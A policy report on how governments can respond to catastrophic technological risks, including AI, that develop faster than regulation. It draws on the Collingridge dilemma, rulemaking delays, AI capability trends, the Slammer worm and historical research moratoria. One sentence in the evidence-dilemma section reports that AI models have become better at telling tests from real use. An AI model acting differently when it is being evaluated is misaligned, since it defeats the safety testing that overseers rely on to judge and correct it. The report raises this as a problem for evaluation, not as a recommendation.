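# Government Responses to Catastrophic Technological Risks That Move Faster Than Regulation

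## What it means for a risk to move faster than regulation

A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or destruction on a national or global scale, from which recovery would be slow or impossible. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens carry such a risk, and many researchers think the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems do too. Governments normally control dangerous technologies by regulation. A legislature passes a law, an agency writes detailed rules under it, and inspectors and courts enforce the rules. This process usually takes years, but a technology can become dangerous in months, and an accident or attack can be over in minutes. This report examines what governments can still do when a danger arrives before the rules meant to control it.

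Scholars disagree about how well governments have controlled dangerous technologies. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, judges that governments have failed in recent decades to regulate technologies such as autonomous weapons and synthetic biology. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, finds "remarkable success" in forty years of environmental and safety policy in the industrial democracies, with civil aviation and even nuclear power among the examples. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finds a mixed record on nuclear weapons. The danger of nuclear war remains, but no state has used the weapons in war since 1945, and only ten states have ever acquired them, although President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 might have them by the 1970s.

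These writers largely agree about what happened but disagree about why, and about which technologies make a fair comparison. Trager admits that nobody can know with much certainty which biological weapons states would have built without the treaty that bans them. Some of the confusion comes from the word "fast", which people use to mean at least three different things.

### Development, spread and event

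The speed of development is the rate at which engineers make a technology more capable. AI is the obvious current example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, covers AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision. It reports that by the end of 2025 agents could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A law drafted at the start of 2025 would have described systems that developers had replaced by the end of the year.

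The speed of spread is the rate at which a technology reaches new users. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Anthropic (2025), itself an AI developer, estimated that AI reached levels of use in two years that took the internet around five. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a dispute over whether such figures matter. Skeptics say that sign-ups mislead, and that the proper measure is how deeply businesses and institutions have built the technology into their work, a process slowed by liability worries, regulatory approval and reorganization. For catastrophic risk, the right measure depends on the harm. Sign-ups are a fair guide if one malicious user with access is enough to cause it. Integration is the better measure if the harm would come from hospitals and banks all relying on the same faulty system, and a government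 then probably has longer to act.

Speed can also mean how quickly an accident or attack unfolds once it has begun. Trager warns that autonomous weapons may make decisions so quickly that people struggle to manage even the parts of a crisis they still control. Legislatures and cabinets cannot act on that timescale.

A technology can be fast in one sense and slow in another. A nuclear missile reaches its target in well under an hour, yet nuclear weapons have spread to only ten states in about eight decades. Governments had years to negotiate over who should own the weapons but would have almost no time to negotiate over a launch. Calling nuclear weapons "faster than regulation" therefore gives a government very little guidance unless it is clear which speed is meant.

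### What a government can use besides regulation

Some of a government's legal instruments take longer than others to have any effect, and treaties are usually the slowest. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, so the most reluctant of the important states tends to determine how long the process takes. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for eight years under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. Trager reports that in December 2021 they barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion.

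A statute needs a majority in one legislature rather than consent among rivals, but Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation still typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. An agency rule is a detailed regulation that officials write under an existing statute. It needs no new vote, but officials commonly have to publish a draft, hear objections and defend the result in court, which can also take years.

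An executive order is an instruction from a president to the rest of the executive branch, and it can take effect the day the president signs it. The United States used one in 2023 to set out principles for AI and assign safety tasks to many federal agencies. But an executive order can use only the powers the executive already holds, and a later president can cancel it.

An emergency order compels people directly, for example to leave a town, close a border, or stop trading. Officials can issue one within hours if they have pre-delegated authority, which is legal power to act in an emergency, granted in advance to a named official or body. After the reactor failures at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, the authorities evacuated the surrounding communities. Parson credits the evacuation with keeping public exposure so low that projected radiation deaths round to zero, but attributes roughly fifty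 deaths among ill and elderly people to the evacuation itself.

The fastest rules are those that engineers have already built into equipment. During the Cold War the United States developed the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization, and shared the technology with the Soviet Union. Similarly, an automatic stop halts a process that crosses a preset limit, with no new human decision. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in 1999 that the design of a technology regulates what people do with it, much as a law would, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) repeats the point for AI.

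The order from treaty to built-in rule reflects how soon each instrument takes effect after the decision to use it. This ranking can mislead because it leaves out preparation. Engineers may need years to design a lock and fit it to every weapon, and they have to foresee the failure they want to prevent.

Governments can also act without writing a rule for the public. They pay for much scientific research and can attach conditions to the money or withhold it, which is one reason Parson thinks dangerous research is easier to control than dangerous products. They can also restrict exports. Vermeer lists measures against the spread of nuclear weapons, from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to the suppliers' group that has restrained trade in nuclear materials since 1974. Vermeer finds that controls on physical things have generally worked better than controls on knowledge.

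A government that regulates slowly may still be able to respond to a fast-moving risk, but it shouldn't rely on writing new regulations once the danger is close. Much of what it can do in an emergency depends on what it did beforehand. An emergency order generally needs a statute behind it, and export controls are less effective if other suppliers refuse to join.

### Why the rules come late

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and agencies that govern it. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, gave what has become a standard account. In his account, technology is accelerating while the law is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures deadlock, rule-making has become more rigid, and courts take a very long time. As a result, some problems are governed by obsolete rules and others by no meaningful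 rules.

Some AI rules already show how regulation can become outdated. They use the amount of computing power used to train a model to decide which safety requirements apply. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power after training, when it answers a question, so these rules may now miss systems they should cover. More general wording does not always prevent this problem. Congress tried to write the 1976 Copyright Act in terms that would fit any technology, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts, but home video recorders and digital streaming still led to disputes that no one in Congress had foreseen.

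*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legislatures can amend or repeal laws, courts can reinterpret them, and a legal system can even change its own procedures for making law, but it accepts that the law often reacts too late to be effective. Parson's history of pollution control is more encouraging. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone made them cleaner, but regulation did catch up. Parson cautions that catching up works only if nature can withstand the damage without collapsing in the meantime. This condition is crucial for catastrophic risks because a city can live through some decades of smog, but amending the law after a nuclear war would not undo the damage.

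In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant recommends "soft law", meaning standards, guidelines and codes of conduct that lack legal force. Companies and officials can write these quickly. Marchant defends them without much enthusiasm, as perhaps "the worst form of governance, except for all the others." A company can, however, drop a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well the industry's voluntary measures work over the long term.

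Faster lawmaking would help with all of this, but it would not solve the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, people can change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 the car's design was easy to change, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the trouble with lead in gasoline. Today the harms are obvious, but changing the car means changing many other things that have grown up around it.

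Dependence of this kind is only one reason a mature technology is hard to change. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, identify others in Collingridge's work. Rival firms or states compete to perfect the same design and stop looking at alternatives. Experts with a stake in the design shield it from criticism. Long construction times, huge units and specialized infrastructure also make mistakes slow and expensive to undo.

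Collingridge thought people should prefer decisions they can reverse, because they choose technologies in ignorance and will get some of them wrong. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A decision is reversible if people can discover its mistakes quickly and cheaply and correct them before the damage is large. In practice, that means keeping several technical options open, choosing many small units over a few giant ones, and avoiding heavy fixed costs when the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown.

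Croy objects that reversibility costs money, and that how much to spend on it depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which is the kind of forecast Collingridge had ruled out. Croy would settle for keeping some reversible options among those under development, and notes that a less flexible path can be reasonable in a race against time, such as the search for an AIDS cure. The objection is good for ordinary technologies but weaker where a mistake could kill millions, because then even a rough guess at the odds can justify paying for reversibility. The remedy's bigger weakness here is that it only works before the irreversible step, such as a developer publishing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model run), after which nobody can recall the copies.

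The dilemma is more severe in some cases than in others. Parson separates knowledge from control and finds that at least one is often strong in real cases. A new factory process may be unfamiliar but emit familiar pollutants, so regulators know early on what to look for. Knowledge of nuclear reactor risks was poor because serious accidents are rare and have tangled causes, but control was stronger because a small number of competent operators ran the plants and could build in several layers of protection. The hard cases are those where people discover a new way of causing harm, where the harm depends on how millions of users behave, or where the technology is too loosely defined to regulate neatly, a group in which Parson includes AI.

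Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. Policymakers who act early may impose useless or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried that delay would make control expensive, whereas here the main danger is that the harm may happen before governments act. Evidence is slow to accumulate partly because AI developers keep to themselves much of what they know about their training data and internal safety tests, which a law can require them to disclose. Gaps in the science are harder to fix by law. Tests before release still do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

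### Telling a success from a lucky escape

A government measure can coincide with a good outcome without causing it, so every case needs the same four tests.

1. Did the measure take effect before the main harm? The answer depends on naming the harm. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 came far too late for Hiroshima, but it came before the wide spread of weapons that Kennedy had predicted.
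2. Did it change the outcome? Perfect compliance is the wrong standard. The Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons on a large scale, yet Trager argues that the ban still mattered, because scientists elsewhere could not openly work on such weapons.
3. Does luck or cost explain the result better? In the 1970s biologists paused their first experiments in splicing DNA from different organisms, assessed the danger and went ahead under tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed. Parson allows that this may have been good risk management, or a perilous step by people who were "simply being lucky". Cost is a rival explanation of another kind. Powerful states accepted bans on chemical and biological weapons partly because they thought other weapons worked better, so the bans are weak evidence that states will give up something they badly want.
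4. Did the effect last? The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships after the First World War, but only briefly. South Africa dismantled its nuclear arsenal altogether.

Epidemics and stock market crashes also belong among the cases, even where technology did not cause them, because they test how fast governments respond. Officials have to notice the danger, decide and act while losses mount by the day or, in a modern market, by the second, and how long they took is unusually well documented. These cases are poor evidence on whether a government can restrain people who are building something dangerous and want to continue.

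## Estimating whether there is time to act

A government has time to act if its response will take effect before the danger grows too large to manage. Judging this requires estimating how long the response will take and how much the danger will grow in that time, and officials often have poor figures for both.

### The parts of the response lag

The response lag is the time from the first usable sign of danger until a government measure takes effect. It has four parts. Detection lasts until the responsible officials recognize the sign as a warning. Decision lasts until someone with the authority orders a measure. Implementation lasts until people have carried out the order, for instance by hiring inspectors or fitting equipment. The time to effect is any further delay before the measure works. A vaccine, for example, protects people only after their bodies have responded to it.

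If a danger doubles every period T, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) during a lag of length L. With a doubling time of one month, it grows 64-fold during a six-month lag and 32-fold during a five-month lag. Shortening any part of the lag by one doubling time halves how large the danger is when the lag ends.

If a danger doubles in size every T days and becomes unmanageable at K times its present size, the government has T × log₂K days to act. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. Doubling the size of the emergency the government can handle adds only T days.

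The formula overestimates growth that is nearing a limit, as when an epidemic has few people left to infect. The doubling time can also change, and if growth is speeding up, a government that treats it as fixed will overestimate how long it has to act. The formula does not apply to harm that comes in one step, such as a nuclear detonation, because no quantity is growing. If the chance of such an event is a constant p per month, the chance that it happens during a lag of L months is 1 − (1 − p)^L. At one percent a month, the risk over a four-year lag is about 38 percent.

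### How long governments take

*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, traced 16 important rules from the start of work to final publication. They took just over four years on average and ranged from about one year to nearly fourteen. Four rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission averaged just over a year, while those from the Food and Drug Administration averaged seven years. The sample does not represent all agencies or rules, and the starting dates are the agencies' own best estimates.

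Four years probably understates the response lag. Staff had sometimes worked on an issue for years before rulemaking officially began, and the count stops at publication, before companies have complied or courts have heard any challenge. For most of the 16 rules, preparing the proposal took at least as long as everything that followed, including public comment. Cutting the comment period alone would therefore leave much of the delay.

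Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether American rulemaking is clogged, or "ossified". Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that courts, presidents and Congress had imposed so many reviews and analyses that agencies had begun to avoid making rules. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990 and found that the department had kept issuing many rules, fairly quickly. Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that such counts consist mostly of routine rules, whereas the extra procedures burden the few that are costly and contested.

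GAO's work offers evidence for both sides. Federal agencies publish over 2,000 final rules a year, which suggests that rulemaking is not paralyzed. But officials told GAO that rules on complex or new issues typically take longer, and a rule on a new catastrophic risk would be both. Pierce's view is therefore the safer one to plan on. Economic importance alone is a poor predictor of delay, however, since some of the less important rules in GAO's sample took nearly as long as the major ones, or longer. A deadline from Congress or a court can also speed up rulemaking.

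Agencies can issue a rule much faster when the law lets them skip publishing a draft for comment. They may do so if they find "good cause", meaning that the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 55 major rules that agencies expedited in response to COVID-19. Agencies cited good cause for 41 of them. The health department declared a public health emergency on January 31, 2020, and by April it had used the exception to loosen the rules of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs.

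Agencies gave up some economic analysis to act this quickly. Only 18 of the 55 rules (33 percent) included any information on their economic effects, compared with 93 percent of the similar rules that agencies issued before and after the emergency. Their speed is also weak evidence that agencies could restrain a dangerous industry just as fast. Thirty of the expedited rules implemented a single program of loans to small businesses, and Congress had specifically told the agency in charge to skip the usual notice. A company ordered to halt its main product would also have far more reason to fight a rule in court than a business waiting for a loan.

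The grounding of American air traffic on September 11, 2001, was quicker still. According to the 9/11 Commission's report (2004), controllers heard a hijacker's voice from the first aircraft at about 8:24 a.m. At about 9:42, after news that a plane had hit the Pentagon, Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration's command center, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport, which nobody had done before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, and the skies were almost empty by shortly after noon.

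Sliney needed no new law or equipment to order the airliners to land. Controllers were already in radio contact with them, and pilots already had a legal duty to follow controllers' instructions. The command center regularly held flights on the ground for bad weather, so its staff knew how to pass on a nationwide instruction. The pilots would also have landed within hours anyway, and officials could easily reverse the order.

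Even so, detection and decision took 78 minutes, and by then the hijackers had struck all three buildings they would hit. The Commission identified only four hijackings, so there is no sign that the order prevented another. The order was carried out remarkably well, but too late to prevent the main harm. To copy it, a government would need a similar network already in place, and most dangerous technologies have nothing like air traffic control.

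### A worm that outran any order

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. The Slammer worm began to spread on January 25, 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) calculated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes.

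Ten minutes is about 70 doublings at that rate. Starting from one machine, that would give more than a billion trillion infections, but the researchers counted about 75,000, so growth must have leveled off early. At full speed, reaching 75,000 takes only about 16 doublings, or two and a quarter minutes. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a fuller account by the same team, is consistent with this arithmetic. It reports that the worldwide rate at which infected machines probed for new victims grew more slowly after about three minutes, because the worm had overloaded the networks it needed to spread.

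Slammer spread so fast because the whole worm fit into one small packet of data, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to wait for each target to answer, and the number of infected machines doubled every 37 minutes.

Network operators responded quickly to Slammer by ordinary standards, with many sites blocking its traffic within an hour. The blocks relieved the congestion, but *Slammer Worm Dissection* reports that they did nothing to limit the spread because almost every susceptible machine was already infected. Code Red spread more slowly, so the number of infected machines would only have tripled during an hour's delay.

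No official could have issued a useful order to stop the Slammer worm once it had begun to spread, but there had been a usable sign of danger earlier. In July 2002, a researcher had found the flaw that the worm later exploited, and Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public. Defenders therefore had about six months to act before the outbreak. A government that counts only from when the harm begins may wrongly conclude that it never had time to act.

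Slammer was also a mild case. It carried no code designed to do damage, although the traffic it generated still led to canceled flights and disabled cash machines. Blocking that traffic caused little disruption only because the worm used a network port that little important traffic needed.

### What the AI trend can and cannot measure

The best-known growth rate in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers give AI agents a set of mostly software tasks and record how long human experts take to do the same tasks. They then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which that predicted chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works alone. An agent with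 a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks of that length several times faster than a person would.

The trend is often summarized as one doubling every four months. At that rate, a four-year rulemaking spans 12 doublings, or about 4,000-fold growth. The result depends heavily on which years go into the estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three periods, which can be used to calculate the growth over an average rulemaking.

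| Models released | Doubling time | Doublings in four years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 7.4 | about 170-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 11.2 | about 2,300-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 16.4 | about 90,000-fold |

These figures are not forecasts. The best model METR had measured by the end of 2025 had a horizon of about five hours, and 12 doublings would take that to about ten years of full-time work. But even the slowest estimate implies enormous change before an average rule is published.

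This does not mean that AI becomes 4,000 times as dangerous. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check whether they were done successfully. Most real work is messier, and agents do worse at it. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

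METR's latest update shows the same unevenness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

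Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader criticism, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, extrapolations of METR's trend give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmark by less than two years at METR's post-2023 rate, and a four-year rulemaking would still be too slow. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. If so, governments have more time than the chart suggests, and the difference grows each month.

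Danger also depends on factors that task-length charts leave out, such as who can use a system and how well potential victims have protected themselves. Some dangers also increase suddenly. A model that can complete nine of the ten stages of an attack may be nearly harmless until the next improvement lets it complete the tenth. One doubling in task length might add almost no risk and the next a great deal, so the trend is better used as a warning that rules will quickly become outdated than as a measure of risk.

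### Whether waiting keeps options open

When the time available is so uncertain, waiting is appealing. Officials will know more later and be less likely to write a rule that soon becomes outdated, as the computing thresholds for AI have begun to do. Waiting also seems to keep every option open.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that this argument depends on which choice can be undone. They were writing about land use. A government that leaves a valley wild can still dam it later, but it cannot restore the valley after building the dam. If it expects to learn more about the valley's worth, it should be more reluctant to build than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits would suggest.

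Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two years, with a one-in-ten chance of causing harm worth 150 in the second year. Everyone will learn at the end of the first year whether it is dangerous. Releasing it irreversibly now is worth 20 minus an expected harm of 15, or 5, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting a year and releasing it only if it proves safe is better, because it is worth nine-tenths of 10, or 9. But if the government could withdraw the technology after a year if it proved dangerous, releasing it now would be worth 10 plus 9, or 19, so waiting is better in this example only because the release is irreversible.

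When a technology is already on its way to market, a regulator cannot preserve the option of controlling it by doing nothing. Companies take the irreversible step of releasing the product while officials gather evidence. In the example, this regulator believes it has chosen the 9 but gets the 5.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to AI and other powerful new technologies in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a technology raises productivity in many sectors but may allow disastrous misuse, and society learns about the risk over time. The best path is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage.

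The value of waiting depends partly on how people learn about the danger. The example assumed that the danger would become clear after a year whether or not anyone used the technology. If people can learn about it only through use, they learn nothing by waiting. Releasing the technology in the second year would then be worth 10 minus 15, so a government that waited would never release it and would get zero. Immediate release, worth 5, would be better. Developers are right that some faults show up only in use, but this supports small trials that someone can stop rather than full release. Delay also harms people if the technology would have cured diseases. The irreversibility argument is strong when the possible harm is catastrophic and permanent and safe testing is possible, but much weaker for ordinary products.

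### How to notice that the estimate was wrong

Forecasts that repeatedly miss in the same direction suggest that the assumed doubling time is wrong, though a single miss is weak evidence. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR had measured a model at roughly 12 hours, up from five. In early March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecasts "already feel much too conservative". If a 12-hour horizon in March doubled every 131 days, it would pass 50 hours by December.

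Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because the plausible range ran from about 5 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more. In May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. When the fastest-improving systems exceed what a test can measure, officials should treat this as a sign that time may be short. Results could level off because the test has no harder questions, even if the systems are still improving.

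Errors in the level of a trend usually matter less than errors in its rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 because people differ so much in how long they take on tasks, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 shifts projected dates by about five months. The rate is less certain if AI is speeding up its own development. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, and such feedback would shorten the doubling time.

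Officials can misjudge their own speed just as badly. When GAO asked agencies how long their rules took, only the Department of Transportation initially produced data showing that it routinely compared its progress with its targets. GAO recommended that other agencies do the same and find out why they missed their targets. For a fast-moving risk, officials also need to compare the months of work left on a rule with the latest estimate of the months left to act. If the work will take longer, the government needs an instrument it can use sooner, even if the ordinary rule is on schedule.

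The estimate can also be too pessimistic. If figures like Naam's hold up over several more months, the case for emergency shortcuts weakens, and agencies have time for the public comment and economic analysis that they largely skipped in 2020.

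## Halting research while rules are written

When a danger will arrive before a government can write rules for it, the government can try to delay the danger. Halting the research is the earliest way to do this, because nobody has yet built the technology that needs regulating.

Scientists and governments have tried secrecy, voluntary agreements, funding restrictions, and laws. Secrecy lets the work continue but keeps the results from rivals, so it appeals most when a rival could use them in a war. It fails if one capable group publishes. A voluntary moratorium (a temporary halt) can start within days, and those who agree to it usually understand the experiments best. But nobody can punish a scientist who ignores it. A government that funds research can stop paying almost as quickly and can penalize cheating, but it has little power over researchers with private or foreign funding. A law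 covers everyone in the country but is slow to pass.

### Fission research, 1939–1940

The physicist Leó Szilárd began to worry about nuclear explosives in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms can split. If one neutron could break up an atom and release two more, the reaction might sustain itself and give off enormous energy. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilárd patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and disliked secrecy in science. Szilárd had expected as much, writing that it would seem "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

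News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each split atom released. On February 2, Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that American physicists might ask for secrecy and would cable him if they did. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilárd and Enrico Fermi had found the same thing at Columbia University. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong but had agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers.

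Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate.

Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that every laboratory would honor a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. His team also wanted to publish first because it needed money to develop nuclear power, and it believed from a mistaken American news release that the main result was already out. In April, *Nature* printed the team's estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and official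 research programs followed.

Secrecy worked better a year later. In early 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low, so graphite could slow the neutrons in a reactor without stopping the reaction. Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but their senior colleague George Pegram took Szilárd's side. Louis Turner of Princeton also held back a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

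The US government declined to help, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves if they thought it necessary. In June, two Berkeley scientists who had not seen the connection with fission published work that was a step toward plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, who had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors and proposed that his group review every fission paper before publication. Authors would keep their original dates and could expect to publish eventually. Within weeks, Weart writes, the physicists had imposed total censorship on American fission research.

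Weart thinks that publishing the graphite measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the Second World War. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The effect is plausible but hard to prove. The physicist Wilhelm Hanle suspected that impurities had spoiled the German measurement, but the army stayed with heavy water, and it might have done the same if the American figure had been published.

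Other scholars are less impressed with the secrecy, including two reviewed in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Katja Grace judged Szilárd's success limited or ambiguous at best, and Toby Ord stressed that Soviet spies later got into the American bomb project. A halt in publication can also reveal that secret work is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

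The censorship was not intended to halt the research, and it did not. It may have kept Germany behind while the United States built the weapon Szilárd had feared, so it is much better evidence that censorship can protect a lead than that it can prevent a technology from being developed.

### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment.

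In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider setting guidelines for such work, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The request covered only a small part of molecular biology, and scientists could see when it was likely to end.

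About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the safeguards for each experiment matched its estimated risk, and that a few experiments should still wait. NIH turned the principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory whose staff followed good practices, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment relied on bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain until no more than one cell in 100 million was likely to survive outside, and for EK3 they had to confirm this with further tests, including some in animals.

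DNA from species closer to humans needed stricter containment, because it was more likely to carry viruses that could infect people. Random pieces of primate DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, so a laboratory with less physical containment could compensate by using a more weakened bacterium. NIH prohibited some experiments, such as deliberately releasing the altered organisms.

The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, and NIH (2026) still describes them as a condition of its awards. Most companies followed them voluntarily. Local governments could go further. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them.

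NIH began to relax the rules in 1978. Specialists had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become an epidemic germ. In a government experiment, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus proved far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The new organisms had also caused no known illness in years of work. The restrictions were easy to correct, a quality Collingridge valued in rules. Because they were guidelines rather than a statute, NIH could loosen them without waiting for Congress, which had considered several bills and passed none.

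NIH is now preparing to replace them. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposed a policy that would cover all biohazards, not just recombinant DNA, and remove some requirements for low-risk work. Public comment closed on October 19.

### Making viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two research groups, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers often use ferrets as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new abilities. Supporters hoped the work would show which mutations to watch for in wild viruses.

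An American advisory board first asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out of two flu papers the details that would let others repeat the work. It withdrew the request a few months later, and both papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile, in January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in their research, which they extended to about a year. They had resumed work by the time the US government released new policies in February 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

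Researchers observed the pause, but it did not settle whether anyone should do these experiments. In 2014, accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, revived the argument. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The order affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10. The funding halt lasted until December 2017, six years into the debate, when the health department issued rules for deciding which such experiments to fund. Klotz and Koblentz called the principles reasonable but thought the review process needed strengthening.

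In May 2025, President Trump ordered a broader halt, suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House promised a replacement policy within 120 days. NIH issued instructions to grant holders two days after the order. By May 9, no other federal agency had done so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

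The administration missed its own deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the policy for NIH, told the magazine Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. The suspension remained in force in the meantime, so the delay did not allow the research to resume, but scientists worked for over a year without settled rules on what they could do.

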